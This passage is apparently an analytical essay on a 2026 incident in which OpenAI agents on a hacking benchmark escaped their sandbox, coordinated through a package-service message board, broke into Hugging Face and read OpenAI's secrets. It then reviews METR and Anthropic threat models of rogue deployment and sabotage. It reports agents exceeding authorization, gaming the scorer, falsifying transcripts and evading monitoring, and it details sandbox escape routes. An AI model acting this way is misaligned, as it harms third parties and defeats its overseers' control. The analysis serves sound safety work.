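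The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability with 898 tasks. Each task gives an agent a program with a known vulnerability, which the agent must exploit to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. OpenAI switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous hacking because it wanted to measure the models' full ability. The Decoder reports that the usual guardrails were off because OpenAI assumed the models would stay inside the sandbox. This left the sandbox as almost the only safeguard against agents that OpenAI had asked to hack as well as they could.

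At least one person at OpenAI expected agents to attack the sandbox itself. On 1 July, a week before the breakout, Abhishek Bhardwaj, a member of its technical staff, gave a public talk on how to build sandboxes for agents. The Stack reports that he warned that attacks could be unintentional and that models might "try to help you in an overzealous fashion and try to get root", meaning full control of a machine. Ordinary containers share the host's kernel, the core of its operating system, so an agent that finds a kernel flaw may be able to break out. Bhardwaj recommended microVMs, small virtual machines that each have their own kernel. An agent that took over its microVM would still have to get through the virtualization software to reach the host. He said this made escape much harder, though still possible.

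Bhardwaj described the attacker and its motive very well. But his remedy concerned the walls of the sandbox, and the agents reached the internet through Artifactory, which OpenAI had deliberately connected to the sandbox. OpenAI also did not require microVMs for all workloads in this research environment until 20 July, after the attack.

Fortune (2026) recalls a milder example from May, when OpenAI disclosed that an internal model had got around its sandbox to post benchmark results on GitHub, although it had been told to post them in a Slack channel.

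### From a note to a break-in

The trouble began on 8 May, while OpenAI was training models rather than testing them. An agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive but had no internet access, so it tried to make Artifactory fetch them. The attempt failed but happened to leave a file in Artifactory. Four days later, an agent in another training run needed a file it could not reach and guessed that another agent might have it. It left a note in Artifactory: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and added their own, using Artifactory as a message board. They could do this without breaking into anything because OpenAI had given them all the same Artifactory credential.

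By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in Artifactory to make it contact the internet for them. Around the same time, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 26 June, agents taking ExploitGym used another flaw to turn the shared credential into an administrator credential.

The next day, a security tool detected probing of the research network and raised an alert. The staff who responded traced the probing to ExploitGym and found that agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and move through the network. They advised that the run did not need to stop.

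A week later, the agents' traffic crashed Artifactory. Responders then found an unauthorized account and other signs that an intruder had gained administrator control of the service. They took it offline and rebuilt it, withdrew the shared credential from new workloads, and blocked the route agents had used to become administrators. Rebuilding it also erased the message board. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July.

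On 8 July, agents reached the internet through Artifactory again and started a new message board by writing messages in the names of folders. On 10 July, one of them found 14 working Hugging Face credentials that users had exposed in a public dataset. The next morning, an agent uploaded a dataset that made a Hugging Face server return private files, and by the afternoon agents were running their own commands on the company's servers. In less than 13 hours, they went from a single server process to administrator-level access in several groups of machines. By 13 July, when Hugging Face locked them out, they had run code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

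Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July, a security tool at OpenAI raised an alert about unusual activity involving Artifactory's accounts. Less than three hours later, agents were reading secrets stored in OpenAI's own cloud systems. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents could read 956 secrets, including credentials for the security tool. On 20 July, the two companies compared the stolen credentials they had found, and OpenAI realized that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face.

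### What the agents wanted

OpenAI invited two outside groups to study the agents' behavior: METR, a nonprofit that had already assessed the risk of rogue deployments inside AI companies, and Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack. Roughly 95 percent of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and teamwork. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public.

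The agents broke into Hugging Face mostly to find out what the scoring program checked, so that they could try to fool it. Many people assumed that they went there to steal the answers, but within hours of starting the main board, the agents had already worked out how to produce the flag for any task. They had also read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would check how they got the flag and fail any agent that had not used the intended vulnerability. On many tasks nobody could exploit that vulnerability, so there was no honest way to pass.

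Wijk and colleagues had AI models classify why 100 agents joined during the busiest hour, allowing several reasons per agent. The models found an interest in the scorer in 97 cases and in solutions or other agents' records in 89. OpenAI's technical report puts more weight on the search for solutions. But OpenAI agrees in a blog post from the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), that in many cases agents kept attacking Hugging Face days after they had the correct flag.

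The agents attacked Hugging Face to fool a check that the scorer did not perform. OpenAI's version of the test checked only the flag, so they could have passed by submitting the one they had. An analyst who asked in advance what an agent might want from outside the sandbox would probably have thought of the answers to the test, but could hardly have predicted this motive. A sandbox with no route to the internet would have stopped the agents whatever they believed, so the analyst would not have needed to predict it.

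Some agents also learned to make their session record show one command while they ran another. Wijk and colleagues found altered records in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, or 7 percent. The alterations they noticed were obvious small tests. In every case they saw, the agent's stated aim was to deceive the scorer rather than people.

Many agents also noted in their reasoning that they had no permission. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." A few refused to take part, but of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 percent joined. Messages from other agents could overcome an agent's doubts. OpenAI describes one agent that planned to run code on Hugging Face's systems but stopped because nobody had authorized it. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this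 as permission. This resembles prompt injection, except that the instruction came from another of OpenAI's agents rather than an outsider.

No control at OpenAI ended the attack. Many of the agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped running at about the same time early on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues could not establish why.

### How much the outside investigators could see

OpenAI set the scope of the investigation, which covered 26 June to 13 July. Almost all the transcripts date from 7 July or later. The scope excluded the agents' earlier behavior in training, the takeover of OpenAI's own systems and the quality of OpenAI's safeguards. The three investigators had six days on site over three visits. They could not run the research model themselves, and they did not see OpenAI's report before publication.

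OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the outside investigators' report, but the investigators state that they note every removal important to their conclusions. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They also acknowledge that in some drafting and editing decisions they considered the risk that companies would stop inviting outside investigators.

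Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. The model made errors that the investigators did not notice for some time, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. It was also one of the two models that had attacked Hugging Face, and the investigators could not rule out that it misled them. Their counts of agents and messages are therefore more reliable than their account of the agents' motives. To check how complete their data was, they traced 100 randomly chosen messages to the agents that had sent them, and concluded that they had slightly more than 90 percent of the activity on the board.

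OpenAI itself is the main source for the warnings of May and June, which matter most for judging what it foresaw. The company has reasons to choose its words carefully. Axios reports that Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed it about the incident and that officials in other states have asked it to preserve documents. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, had called in July for "radical transparency", according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*.

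Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI still had not published the exact prompt it gave the agents. Wijk and colleagues report, however, that the instructions clearly allowed only one specific vulnerability for each task, so a vague prompt is unlikely to explain the attack.

### Five assumptions that failed

OpenAI's design and its staff's decisions depended on at least five assumptions. The company has since named the fourth, and the others are inferences from how the environment worked.

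| Assumption | How it failed | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Runs are isolated from each other | Agents exchanged messages through Artifactory | Absent |
| A package service is not a way out | Artifactory passed agents' requests on to the internet | Controlled, but the control failed |
| One shared credential is harmless | Agents used it to write messages, then turned it into an administrator's credential | Broad category only |
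| An attacker is limited by human attention | Hundreds of agents worked at once and shared what they found | Broad category only |
| An odd event in a test is not a security incident | Staff saw agents moving through the network and let the run continue | Controlled, but the control failed |

OpenAI gave each run its own container and meant the agents to work alone. But none of the risks OpenAI lists concerns messages between agents, and Artifactory, the package store they shared, was never designed to keep its users apart. A data-flow diagram of a single run could easily have hidden the problem, because it would show only one agent collecting packages from the store. A diagram of two runs would have shown a path from one agent to the other through the store.

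The published threat lists might not have helped. OWASP's catalog covers poisoned messages between agents, but analysts reach that threat only if they answer yes to a question about whether the agent works with other agents. As far as OpenAI knew, the correct answer for these tests was no.

The second assumption gets a different grade because OpenAI listed unauthorized outbound traffic as a risk and used Artifactory as part of its defense. OpenAI blocked its agents from accessing the internet directly but let them use a service that had access. EchoLeak exploited a similar weakness, since Microsoft had approved a Teams service that would fetch any outside address. Jason Keirstead, chief technology officer of the security company LangGuard AI, told The Stack that OpenAI's agents had no need for such a service. He would have had people or other agents collect the packages and put them in a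 read-only location. He added that high-security tests often use a "data diode", a device that lets data move only one way.

Preparing packages in advance takes work, and some tasks may need software that nobody expected. These could be good reasons to accept the risk for an ordinary coding task, but they are much weaker reasons to accept it for a hacking test with the safeguards switched off.

OpenAI replies that it had tested the sandbox and that the agents combined several previously unknown flaws. iximiuz Labs' *Thoughts on OpenAI's accidental attack against Hugging Face*, by an engineer who works on containers, gives this some support. The author was not surprised that vulnerabilities can be chained, but found it "way more of a surprise" that agents are already so good at it. By July, though, OpenAI knew that its agents had found unknown flaws in Artifactory. It blocked those routes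 but left the service in place, and agents got out through it again the day after tests resumed. After the attack, OpenAI removed Artifactory from the environment.

The shared credential was convenient because every agent needed the same packages. It also let every agent write to the same store and made their requests harder to tell apart. OpenAI's list includes poor attribution of network activity, a category broad enough to cover a shared credential, but nothing public suggests that anyone had considered what agents could do with this credential. Withdrawing it in July was sensible but did not solve the problem, because agents could write to the new message board without logging in.

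OpenAI's main lesson for threat models concerns the fourth assumption. It writes that organizations should no longer assume that a sophisticated attack needs continuous human direction, proceeds one step at a time, or must stay within what human attackers can track and coordinate. Bhardwaj had described a single agent attacking its sandbox. That description fits the incident only broadly, because hundreds of agents that share discoveries are far more dangerous than the same number working alone.

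Suppose an escape requires three discoveries, and each agent has a 1 percent chance of making any one of them. An agent working alone has a one-in-a-million chance of making all three, so the chance that any of 1,200 such agents escapes is about 0.1 percent. If the agents share what they find, only one of them has to make each discovery, and the chance that the group makes all three is over 99.99 percent. This calculation assumes the agents are independent, but copies of one model tend to have the same ideas and blind spots. Still, a designer who judged the sandbox by what one agent could do would have badly underestimated the danger.

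Some agents risked failing their own task to help the others. They ran experiments that could destroy the program they had to exploit, or set up scripts to send information about the scorer to the board after their own run had ended. One agent pressed another to go through with such an experiment because the result would save "hundreds". An analyst who assumed that each agent cared only about its own score would not have expected this.

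Limits on human attention did affect the defenders. On 19 July, responders began stopping the tests about five and a half hours after the alert, and the agents had started reading OpenAI's secrets well before then.

For the fifth assumption, OpenAI had a control that partly worked. The security tool detected the probing on 27 June, and the staff who investigated it correctly identified the cause but decided to let the run continue. OpenAI does not explain why, but network probing looks less alarming from agents assigned to hack. The company now admits that such behavior does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. US agencies had a similar difficulty in defining control incidents, since the same event can belong to different categories depending on its cause.

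OpenAI already used automated monitors to read the reasoning of models in many training runs and in most of its internal coding work, but not in these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The estimate is probably too favorable, because OpenAI had improved the monitors' ability to recognize this kind of behavior after studying the incident. But the agents openly discussed what they were doing, so even a much weaker monitor might have caught it.

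### What nobody imagined and what staff had already seen

Not foreseeing some of what happened was at most a failure of imagination. Before May, OpenAI may well have had no reason to think that agents would leave each other notes in a package service. Nobody could reasonably have been expected to predict the particular flaws the agents used or their mistaken theory about the scorer.

By the time tests resumed on 7 July, different OpenAI employees had seen the message board, unauthorized internet access, agents probing the network and the takeover of Artifactory. Anyone who had put these observations together would have had most of the threat model that OpenAI published in August. Based on what OpenAI knew at the time, the grade for communication between runs is therefore "absent" at the start of May and "named but uncontrolled" on 7 July, because staff had by then identified the message board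 and nobody had taken steps to prevent another one.

According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for handling incidents in early July did not know about the message board or understand why messages between agents mattered. They responded to what looked like a break-in at one service by fixing the vulnerability and changing the credentials. That is often all a company can do about an ordinary intruder, but this one was OpenAI's own model, which it could have switched off. OpenAI had about six weeks between the first sighting and the second escape. Cline's developers similarly had a report of their exact weakness for 39 days before they acted on it.

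Erasing the message board also did not remove the cause. Willison suspects the key to the incident is that it started while OpenAI was training a new model. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behavior earned a reward. OpenAI found cases in which agents earned rewards by exploiting their surroundings. One agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It broke into where the original was stored, copied it and received full credit. Such probing became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model.

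OpenAI also trained that model during the weeks when the first message board was available. OpenAI thinks this kind of training probably made the idea of a message board more obvious to the agents in July. If so, the tendency to look for messages remained even after wiping Artifactory had deleted them.

OpenAI accepts more blame in its blog post of 26 August than in the technical report it published the same day. In the report, the company writes that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while in the post it writes that they "should have".

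OODA Loop summarizes a news report based on interviews with more than half a dozen people who knew about the matter. The Stack attributes the report to the *Financial Times*. Some of those interviewed said OpenAI had received warnings that its training methods could lead to a breakaway hacking incident, because models in earlier tests had escaped their environments and tried to do real damage. The sources are anonymous, and the summary gives no dates for the warnings. If they are right, some staff knew of the risk, and the grade "absent" reflects only what OpenAI has disclosed.

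### A rare confluence of events

OpenAI describes the incident as an outlier that required a "rare and unexpected confluence of events". The agents had impossible tasks, they persisted for a very long time, and messages from other agents drew them away from their goals. The company points out that it tests models under unusual conditions. When it gave the models the instructions and software its customers use, their tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym fell more than a hundredfold. It also found that the system it offers customers for reviewing risky actions would have flagged many of the agents' steps.

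Those results are reassuring about OpenAI's products, if they hold up outside its own experiments. But they provide little evidence of how rare such events are inside the company, where two of the three conditions were normal. ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and the test's creators suspected that some were impossible. OpenAI admits that at the scale of its training it cannot make sure every task has an intended solution. It had also trained the research model to be persistent, and it gave some agents far more time to reason than its customers can buy.

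The conditions also caused one another. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, 93 percent came from the unsolved 22 percent, and agents that reasoned for longer were more likely to join the board. Multiplying three small probabilities as if they were independent would therefore have given far too low an estimate of the risk.

Agents also started message boards repeatedly. The first appeared in May. After OpenAI erased it, agents started another on 8 July, and about five hours later an agent unaware of that one started the board they used for the attack. Wijk and colleagues add that agents from other companies have set up similar boards. This behavior may be rare in any one agent, since OpenAI launched tens of thousands in July and only about 1,200 used the main board, but a company that launches that many agents should expect to see it.

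The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *OpenAI’s disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*, expects more incidents like this one and complains that the industry deals with its problems by "afterthought, rather than forethought". His view gained some support within weeks, when both Anthropic and Meta said that their models had also hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" and expects other companies' models to reach similar abilities soon, which is hard to reconcile with treating it as an outlier.

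OpenAI's reading is most convincing about the scale of the attack. Without impossible tasks, enormous budgets and a shared place to write, 700 agents probably would not have attacked the same company at once. The reading is much less convincing about why OpenAI was unprepared, because OpenAI's own choices created each of those conditions and its staff had seen the results before July.

### OpenAI's new assumptions

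OpenAI now tells organizations to assume that models can find unknown flaws, exploit them and attack the security controls themselves. It recommends several independent controls for each purpose, so that an attacker has to defeat all of them. It also advises companies to test their defenses continuously with their own AI agents. OpenAI sells such models and would benefit if companies followed this last recommendation, but its own experience supports it. Its staff had tested the sandbox and missed flaws that its agents found within weeks.

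OpenAI is putting risky code in virtual machines and adding two separate layers of network isolation in its research environment. It is designing these defenses on the assumption that an attacker may already control any single machine or service. That assumption would have changed the analysis of Artifactory by requiring analysts to ask what agents could reach after taking it over.

The company now also requires responders to pause an activity when a monitor raises one of the most severe alerts, unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June, the staff on call knew that the alert was real but let the activity continue, which the new rule would not allow. On 19 July, a pause after 30 minutes would have come about two hours before agents began reading the stored secrets. However, the rule depends on someone classifying the alert as severe, and in June the people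 who understood what the agents were doing did not think it was severe.

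## METR's assessment of rogue deployments and the events that followed it

METR published its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) on 19 May, less than eight weeks before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The report presents a threat model of misaligned agents and assesses whether agents used within Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could have started a rogue deployment, meaning a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra led the work and later investigated the July attack, so much of the evidence for checking the report comes from people with a stake in the report's accuracy.

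### Means, motive and opportunity

Each company let METR test its most capable internal models, read their unedited reasoning and see non-public information about how the company used and monitored them.

According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents could finish software projects that would take experts days or weeks when progress was easy to check, but they were much weaker at strategy, stealth and anticipating an opponent. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) describes one test of these weaker skills. METR researcher David Rein collected 16 effective and 16 ineffective plans for defeating Anthropic's monitoring, and Anthropic's best internal models scored near chance at telling them apart.

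METR saw a possible motive for rogue deployments in the way agents cheat. Agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their limits to finish, or to look as if they had. A rogue deployment could attract such an agent because it would provide extra computing power. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, by the advocacy group Secure AI Now, reports that 16 percent of successful runs on the hardest tasks involved cheating. 80,000 Hours describes a run in which Claude Opus 4.6 was told to use an older model, but the account for that model had run out of credit. Claude noted that the scorer checked only the output, and it used a free model it found online instead.

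Agents also had the opportunity, since they often had about the same permissions as employees. Rein spent three weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misaligned model, and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. METR adds that the monitors would have caught him almost immediately if they had also read his notes. Monitors can read the equivalent of those notes for current agents, which have to write out their reasoning on hard tasks. Rein expected Anthropic to catch a misaligned Claude within days, or weeks at most.

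METR concluded that agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment, but could not hide a large one from an active investigation or keep one running against a high-priority effort to shut it down. It expected the robustness of such deployments to "increase substantially in the coming months".

METR's announcement, quoted in backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, limits the scope to agents "intentionally causing harm within an AI company". This excludes customers' agents, honest mistakes and people who misuse a model. METR also gave little weight to experiments designed to provoke misalignment.

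The companies could not veto the report, but they could redact their own information or withdraw without anyone announcing it. METR admits that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its core assessment.

### The 44 incidents

Much of the evidence about motive is in METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue of cases in which agents clearly acted against a user's intentions.

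| Source | Incidents |
|---|---|
| METR's tests of the companies' models | 18 |
| Anthropic's system cards (safety documents published with new models) | 21 |
| An OpenAI blog post | 3 |
| Companies in the assessment, anonymously | 2 |

METR scores each incident for overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope) and deception (the steps it took to avoid detection). Both scales have four tiers, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. Agents in the lowest tier stay within the task's bounds, while those in the highest resist an active investigation or shutdown. Claude Opus 4.7 then places each incident within its tier, although seven of the incidents come from that model's own system card.

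Of the 44 incidents, 25 involve both overreach and deception, and in five the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent in these incidents effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs. METR therefore says routine monitoring could catch all the incidents "if applied". OpenAI had not applied its monitors of agents' reasoning to the tests that led to the July attack.

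The catalogue can't be used to estimate how often agents misbehave or to rank companies by how badly their agents behave. METR found more than 100 cheating solutions in its own tests and kept those that seemed most interesting after a quick review. Nearly half of the incidents came from Anthropic, partly because it publishes so much about its models. METR also can't rule out far more severe incidents that companies missed or kept to themselves. *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026) reports that in May, OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board, and some impersonated its administrator. The case became public only in September, though OpenAI apparently knew about it months earlier.

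### Five things Cotra had wrong

After investigating the July attack, Cotra listed five things she had been very wrong about at the start. She had thought that a few agents broke out separately, or that one agent launched several others. She had suspected that reports of agents leaving each other notes were garbled, and had assumed that the agents wanted the answers to their test. She was also surprised that agents risked their own tasks to help others, and that they went to great lengths to tamper with the records of their actions.

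Cotra formed these mistaken beliefs about one incident when OpenAI had released few details. The May report did not predict how many agents would attack another company or what they would look for there, so her surprise does not by itself show that the report was wrong. It does suggest that METR's researchers found it easier to imagine an attack by a few agents. Cotra had helped lead the most thorough public study of rogue agents, and she still pictured only a handful of them after hearing of a real attack.

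### The May report against the July attack

The table uses the same grades of anticipation as the earlier cases. As an outside assessor, METR could not install controls at OpenAI, so "named but uncontrolled" is about the best grade it could get.

| Subject | In the May report | In July | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motive | Agents cheat and overreach on hard tasks | Agents hacked Hugging Face to help them cheat on a test | Named but uncontrolled |
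| Cooperation | Monitors might collude with the agents they watch | About 1,200 separate agents shared a message board | Broad category only |
| Scale | Agents' abilities will grow | About 700 agents attacked one company | Broad category only |
| Concealment | Agents deceive users and may erase evidence | Agents altered at least 96 transcripts | Named but uncontrolled |
| Time to detection | Days, or weeks at most | Nine days from the break-in | Named but uncontrolled |
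| Victim | Harm within an AI company | Harm to another company as well | Excluded from scope |

METR's assessment was strongest on motive. In *Ajeya Cotra*, an interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Cotra says the investigators found no particular evidence that the agents misbehaved because their task was about hacking. It seems to have mattered much more that so many of the tasks were impossible. She mentions an OpenAI case in which an agent that lacked a tool it needed for a biology task also broke out of its containment and cheated. An engineer who had read METR's report in May would have had good reason to isolate and monitor agents on very hard tasks.

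METR's warning about collusion was much less specific. Secure AI Now reports that METR flagged possible "collusion" between AI monitors and the agents they watch, and 80,000 Hours says companies mostly did not yet consider this a problem. But a monitor covering for an agent is a different threat from hundreds of agents finding each other and dividing up the work. In the scenario 80,000 Hours describes, an agent takes computing power and uses it to run more agents, but OpenAI launched the July agents itself and meant to keep them apart. One of them, which called itself PHASEONE[big], sent out hundreds of assignments. Wijk and colleagues examined 30 randomly chosen agents and found that nine had received work that traced back to PHASEONE[big].

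The attack was also much larger than anything in the report. Cotra says the most ambitious cases there involved one agent working for a few hours. In one, an agent accidentally crashed part of the service that supplied its tasks and tried to hack into METR to restore it. In July, hundreds of agents pursued joint projects for days, and some would have taken even longer to finish.

METR had described a step in concealment that no agent in its catalogue had yet taken successfully. The July agents partly took it by altering their transcripts. At least 20 percent of the agents that Wijk and colleagues studied showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, but they left their written reasoning alone, which is how the investigators found out. Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, still considers current systems relatively bad at hiding misbehavior from human reviewers.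 He links to a case in which OpenAI's monitoring flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later.

OpenAI took nine days to realize that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face, which is within Rein's estimate of days or weeks. But that estimate was for Anthropic, and the delay is much longer if we count from the agents' first messages to each other in May.

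The last grade depends on how strictly one reads METR's phrase "within an AI company". The agents' later takeover of an OpenAI research cluster was clearly in scope.

### Whether July was a rogue deployment

The July agents do not quite fit METR's definition of a rogue deployment, because OpenAI launched them and gave each a task and a budget. Cotra thinks they would probably have started a rogue deployment if one of them had found an easy way to do so, since extra agents without budgets could have worked full time on cheating. As far as the investigators could tell, the agents did not have the necessary permissions by 13 July. This is consistent with METR's conclusion that a small rogue deployment was plausible, which was about agents with employees' permissions.

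METR's other main conclusion, that agents could not withstand a serious response, fits what happened at OpenAI on 19 July. Agents gained administrator access to the research cluster, but Cotra says they were so "loud" that OpenAI soon shut them down. Hugging Face had more trouble. Patel quotes the phrase "self-respawning fleet across 11 nodes" from its technical report, and says the company had to wipe and rebuild one of its core clusters. The phrase could refer to AI models running on those machines or to ordinary programs the agents had left behind.

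The agents hardly tried to hide from people, so their ability to do so went largely untested. The research paper they had read about their test described an automated scorer, and Cotra suspects this is why they worked on fooling a scorer. If the paper had described human reviewers, she thinks the agents would probably have worked just as hard on fooling humans.

### What one event can show about a forecast

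METR wrote "plausibly" and "substantially" and gave no probabilities. A single event can refute a claim that it was impossible, but it is weak evidence about how likely it was. Suppose one forecaster had given a 10 percent chance of an attack like this by the end of July and another had given 60 percent. The attack would favor the second forecaster by six to one, but it would not show that 60 percent was right. We can't make this comparison for METR, because "plausibly" could mean either number.

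METR's forecast that rogue deployments would become more robust is even harder to check, because the July agents ran on different models, in a different setting and with different permissions from the agents METR had assessed. METR would have to repeat its assessment to measure a change in robustness, and it tentatively plans to do so in late 2026.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, complains that companies do not make structured claims about risk that anyone can cleanly verify or falsify, and says it is hard to bound the risk confidently even over a few months. She had made a more definite forecast a few weeks earlier, in a Dwarkesh Podcast interview recorded within days of the August reports. There she says that if agents cannot already set up a covert, persistent rogue deployment, they quite likely will be able to within six months unless security improves dramatically.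 Six months from the interview is about the end of February 2027. The forecast will be hard to check, because agents could have this ability without anyone seeing them use it, and a successful covert deployment would by definition be hard to detect.

### Cheating on a test and seeking power

METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious steps to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios. The July attack did not clearly change that, and there is a good case for treating cheating as a separate threat from power-seeking. An agent that steals a password to pass a test has no further use for it after passing. Some agents in the July attack accepted an early end to their runs in order to get information for the others, which is hard to reconcile with a drive for self-preservation. Moody objects to the word "rogue" as an anthropomorphism that obscures the important issues.

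The two threats also call for different remedies. Cotra recommends removing training tasks that reward cheating, rather than keeping them and punishing agents that get caught. This should make cheating less common, but it might do little about an agent that wanted power for some other reason.

Cotra nevertheless thinks the July attack was much closer to an AI takeover than the cheating of six months earlier. The agents worked hard to get better internet access because it might be useful to the group, often without a specific plan for using it. Computing power, stolen credentials and control of logs are useful for almost any goal, so an ambitious cheater may seek the same things as an agent that wants power. Secure AI Now goes too far in arguing that only a lack of ability separates today's cheating from subverting oversight, because an agent able to take over a company would still need a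 reason to continue after it had passed its test. That difference in motive may matter little to a security team during an attack, though, since the agents that took over OpenAI's research cluster were dangerous whether they wanted a high score or something more.

### METR's call for root-cause investigations

Investigators need to know how training produced an agent's goals to find out what those goals are and whether they will carry over to other situations. On 28 July, METR called on AI companies to keep systematic records of such incidents and to have independent researchers lead, or at least review, investigations of the worst ones. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, investigators would ask which safeguards were active, whether agents colluded and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances.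 They would then try to trace the behavior to particular training runs and judge whether the company's remedies addressed the cause.

A full investigation would require extensive access. Investigators would need to run the models, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. Ideally, they would also test what happens when a model trains without parts of that data. METR expects such an investigation to take weeks or months.

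The investigation that OpenAI agreed to the next day was much narrower. It did not cover whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done more serious harm, or how training had produced their behavior. OpenAI had also deactivated and encrypted the research model behind most of the attack. Cotra considers this a natural response to legal and public pressure but a loss to science. With access to the model, researchers could repeat the test under better security, using impossible tasks that have nothing to do with hacking, and see whether the agents still attacked.

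## Anthropic's risk reports and the incidents of 2026

METR assessed Anthropic from outside, but Anthropic also publishes threat models for its own misaligned agents. It has revised them several times, so we can track the changes and compare each version with what its agents did.

The series began in October 2025 with a pilot report on Claude Opus 4. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) describes six months of work that drew on hundreds of people and identified nine pathways to catastrophic harm. METR and an internal team at Anthropic reviewed the pilot and endorsed its rating of the risk as very low, though they had doubts about some of the arguments and evidence.

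### February: sabotage from within

Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) covers four threats: sabotage by AI models, automated research, and two kinds of chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic defines sabotage as a model autonomously using powerful access inside an organization to exploit, manipulate or tamper with that organization's systems or decisions in a way that raises the risk of a future catastrophe. For example, a model might alter the results of safety research so that its developer trusts a safeguard that doesn't work.

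Anthropic gives priority to sabotage that could raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by half or more, for example from 2 percent to 3 percent.

The report lists eight pathways:

1. A model puts less than its full effort into safety research across many tasks, which researchers call sandbagging.
2. A model undermines particular safety projects.
3. A model hides backdoors in code for future misaligned models to use.
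4. A model poisons the training data of future models.
5. A model copies itself out of the company and operates on its own.
6. A model keeps a rogue deployment running inside the company.
7. A model sabotages research at another large AI developer.
8. A model sabotages decisions within a major government.

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6, the model the February report focuses on, supports a low rating with four claims.

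| Claim | What Anthropic argues |
|---|---|
| 1 | Its current training methods are relatively unlikely to produce a model that consistently pursues dangerous goals |
| 2 | Its tests of Opus 4.6 found no evidence of such goals |
| 3 | Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from those tests |
| 4 | Opus 4.6 is too limited at hidden reasoning and long plans to do ambitious harm easily while safeguards are in place |

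Claims 1 to 3 are meant to show that the model almost certainly has no plan to cause a catastrophe. Claim 4 and the safeguards cover the remaining risk, mainly that the model might act on a dangerous goal in a few unusual situations. Anthropic admits that its evidence against such "context-dependent" misalignment is weaker.

Some of the evidence for Claim 1 came from another model. Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.5 score each of its training environments from 0 to 100 for how much it might encourage a model to seek power. No score was above 18, though the grader failed to run on a small minority of environments. Anthropic also argued that people had used Opus 4.5 widely enough to have noticed if it were consistently pursuing misaligned goals, but this argument depends on the company's ability to notice such behavior.

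Anthropic's February threat model excluded harms too small to affect the risk of a catastrophe, as well as threats in which people intentionally cause the harm. Its definition of sabotage covers only the organization in which the model works, so an agent's attack on a stranger would not count. But the threat model did include "innocent mistakes" in high-stakes situations, which many threat models for misaligned agents omit.

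### April: a stronger model and fewer causes

In April, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) assessed Claude Mythos Preview, a much more capable model that only a small group of customers could use. Because of the limited release, Anthropic dropped the pathways through other developers and governments, leaving six.

It also excluded "honest mistakes" and counted unintended harm only when it was a side effect of a misaligned action. For example, if an agent disabled a monitor to finish its work sooner, the resulting danger would count even if the agent had not thought about it, but the loss from an agent deleting the wrong folder because it misread a name would not.

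Anthropic changed its wording from "catastrophic" outcomes to "significantly harmful" ones. The scope changed little, because the company still prioritized sabotage that could raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by half.

Anthropic rated the risk from Mythos Preview as "very low, but higher than for previous models". It assessed separately how likely the model was to attempt something harmful and how likely such an attempt was to get past Anthropic's safeguards. Mythos Preview was better at hacking than earlier models and worked with less supervision. It also differed so much from Opus 4.6 that good experience with older models was weaker evidence that it would behave safely. Anthropic had found errors in its own training, monitoring, evaluation and security, and considered these errors tolerable for this model but not for more capable ones.

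The April update nearly predicted the motive behind the summer's incidents. Anthropic had seen the model take misaligned actions to complete difficult tasks, and earlier versions had in rare cases hidden what they did. Anthropic did not think this implied a significantly higher risk of the harms it was assessing.

### August: from "very low" to "low"

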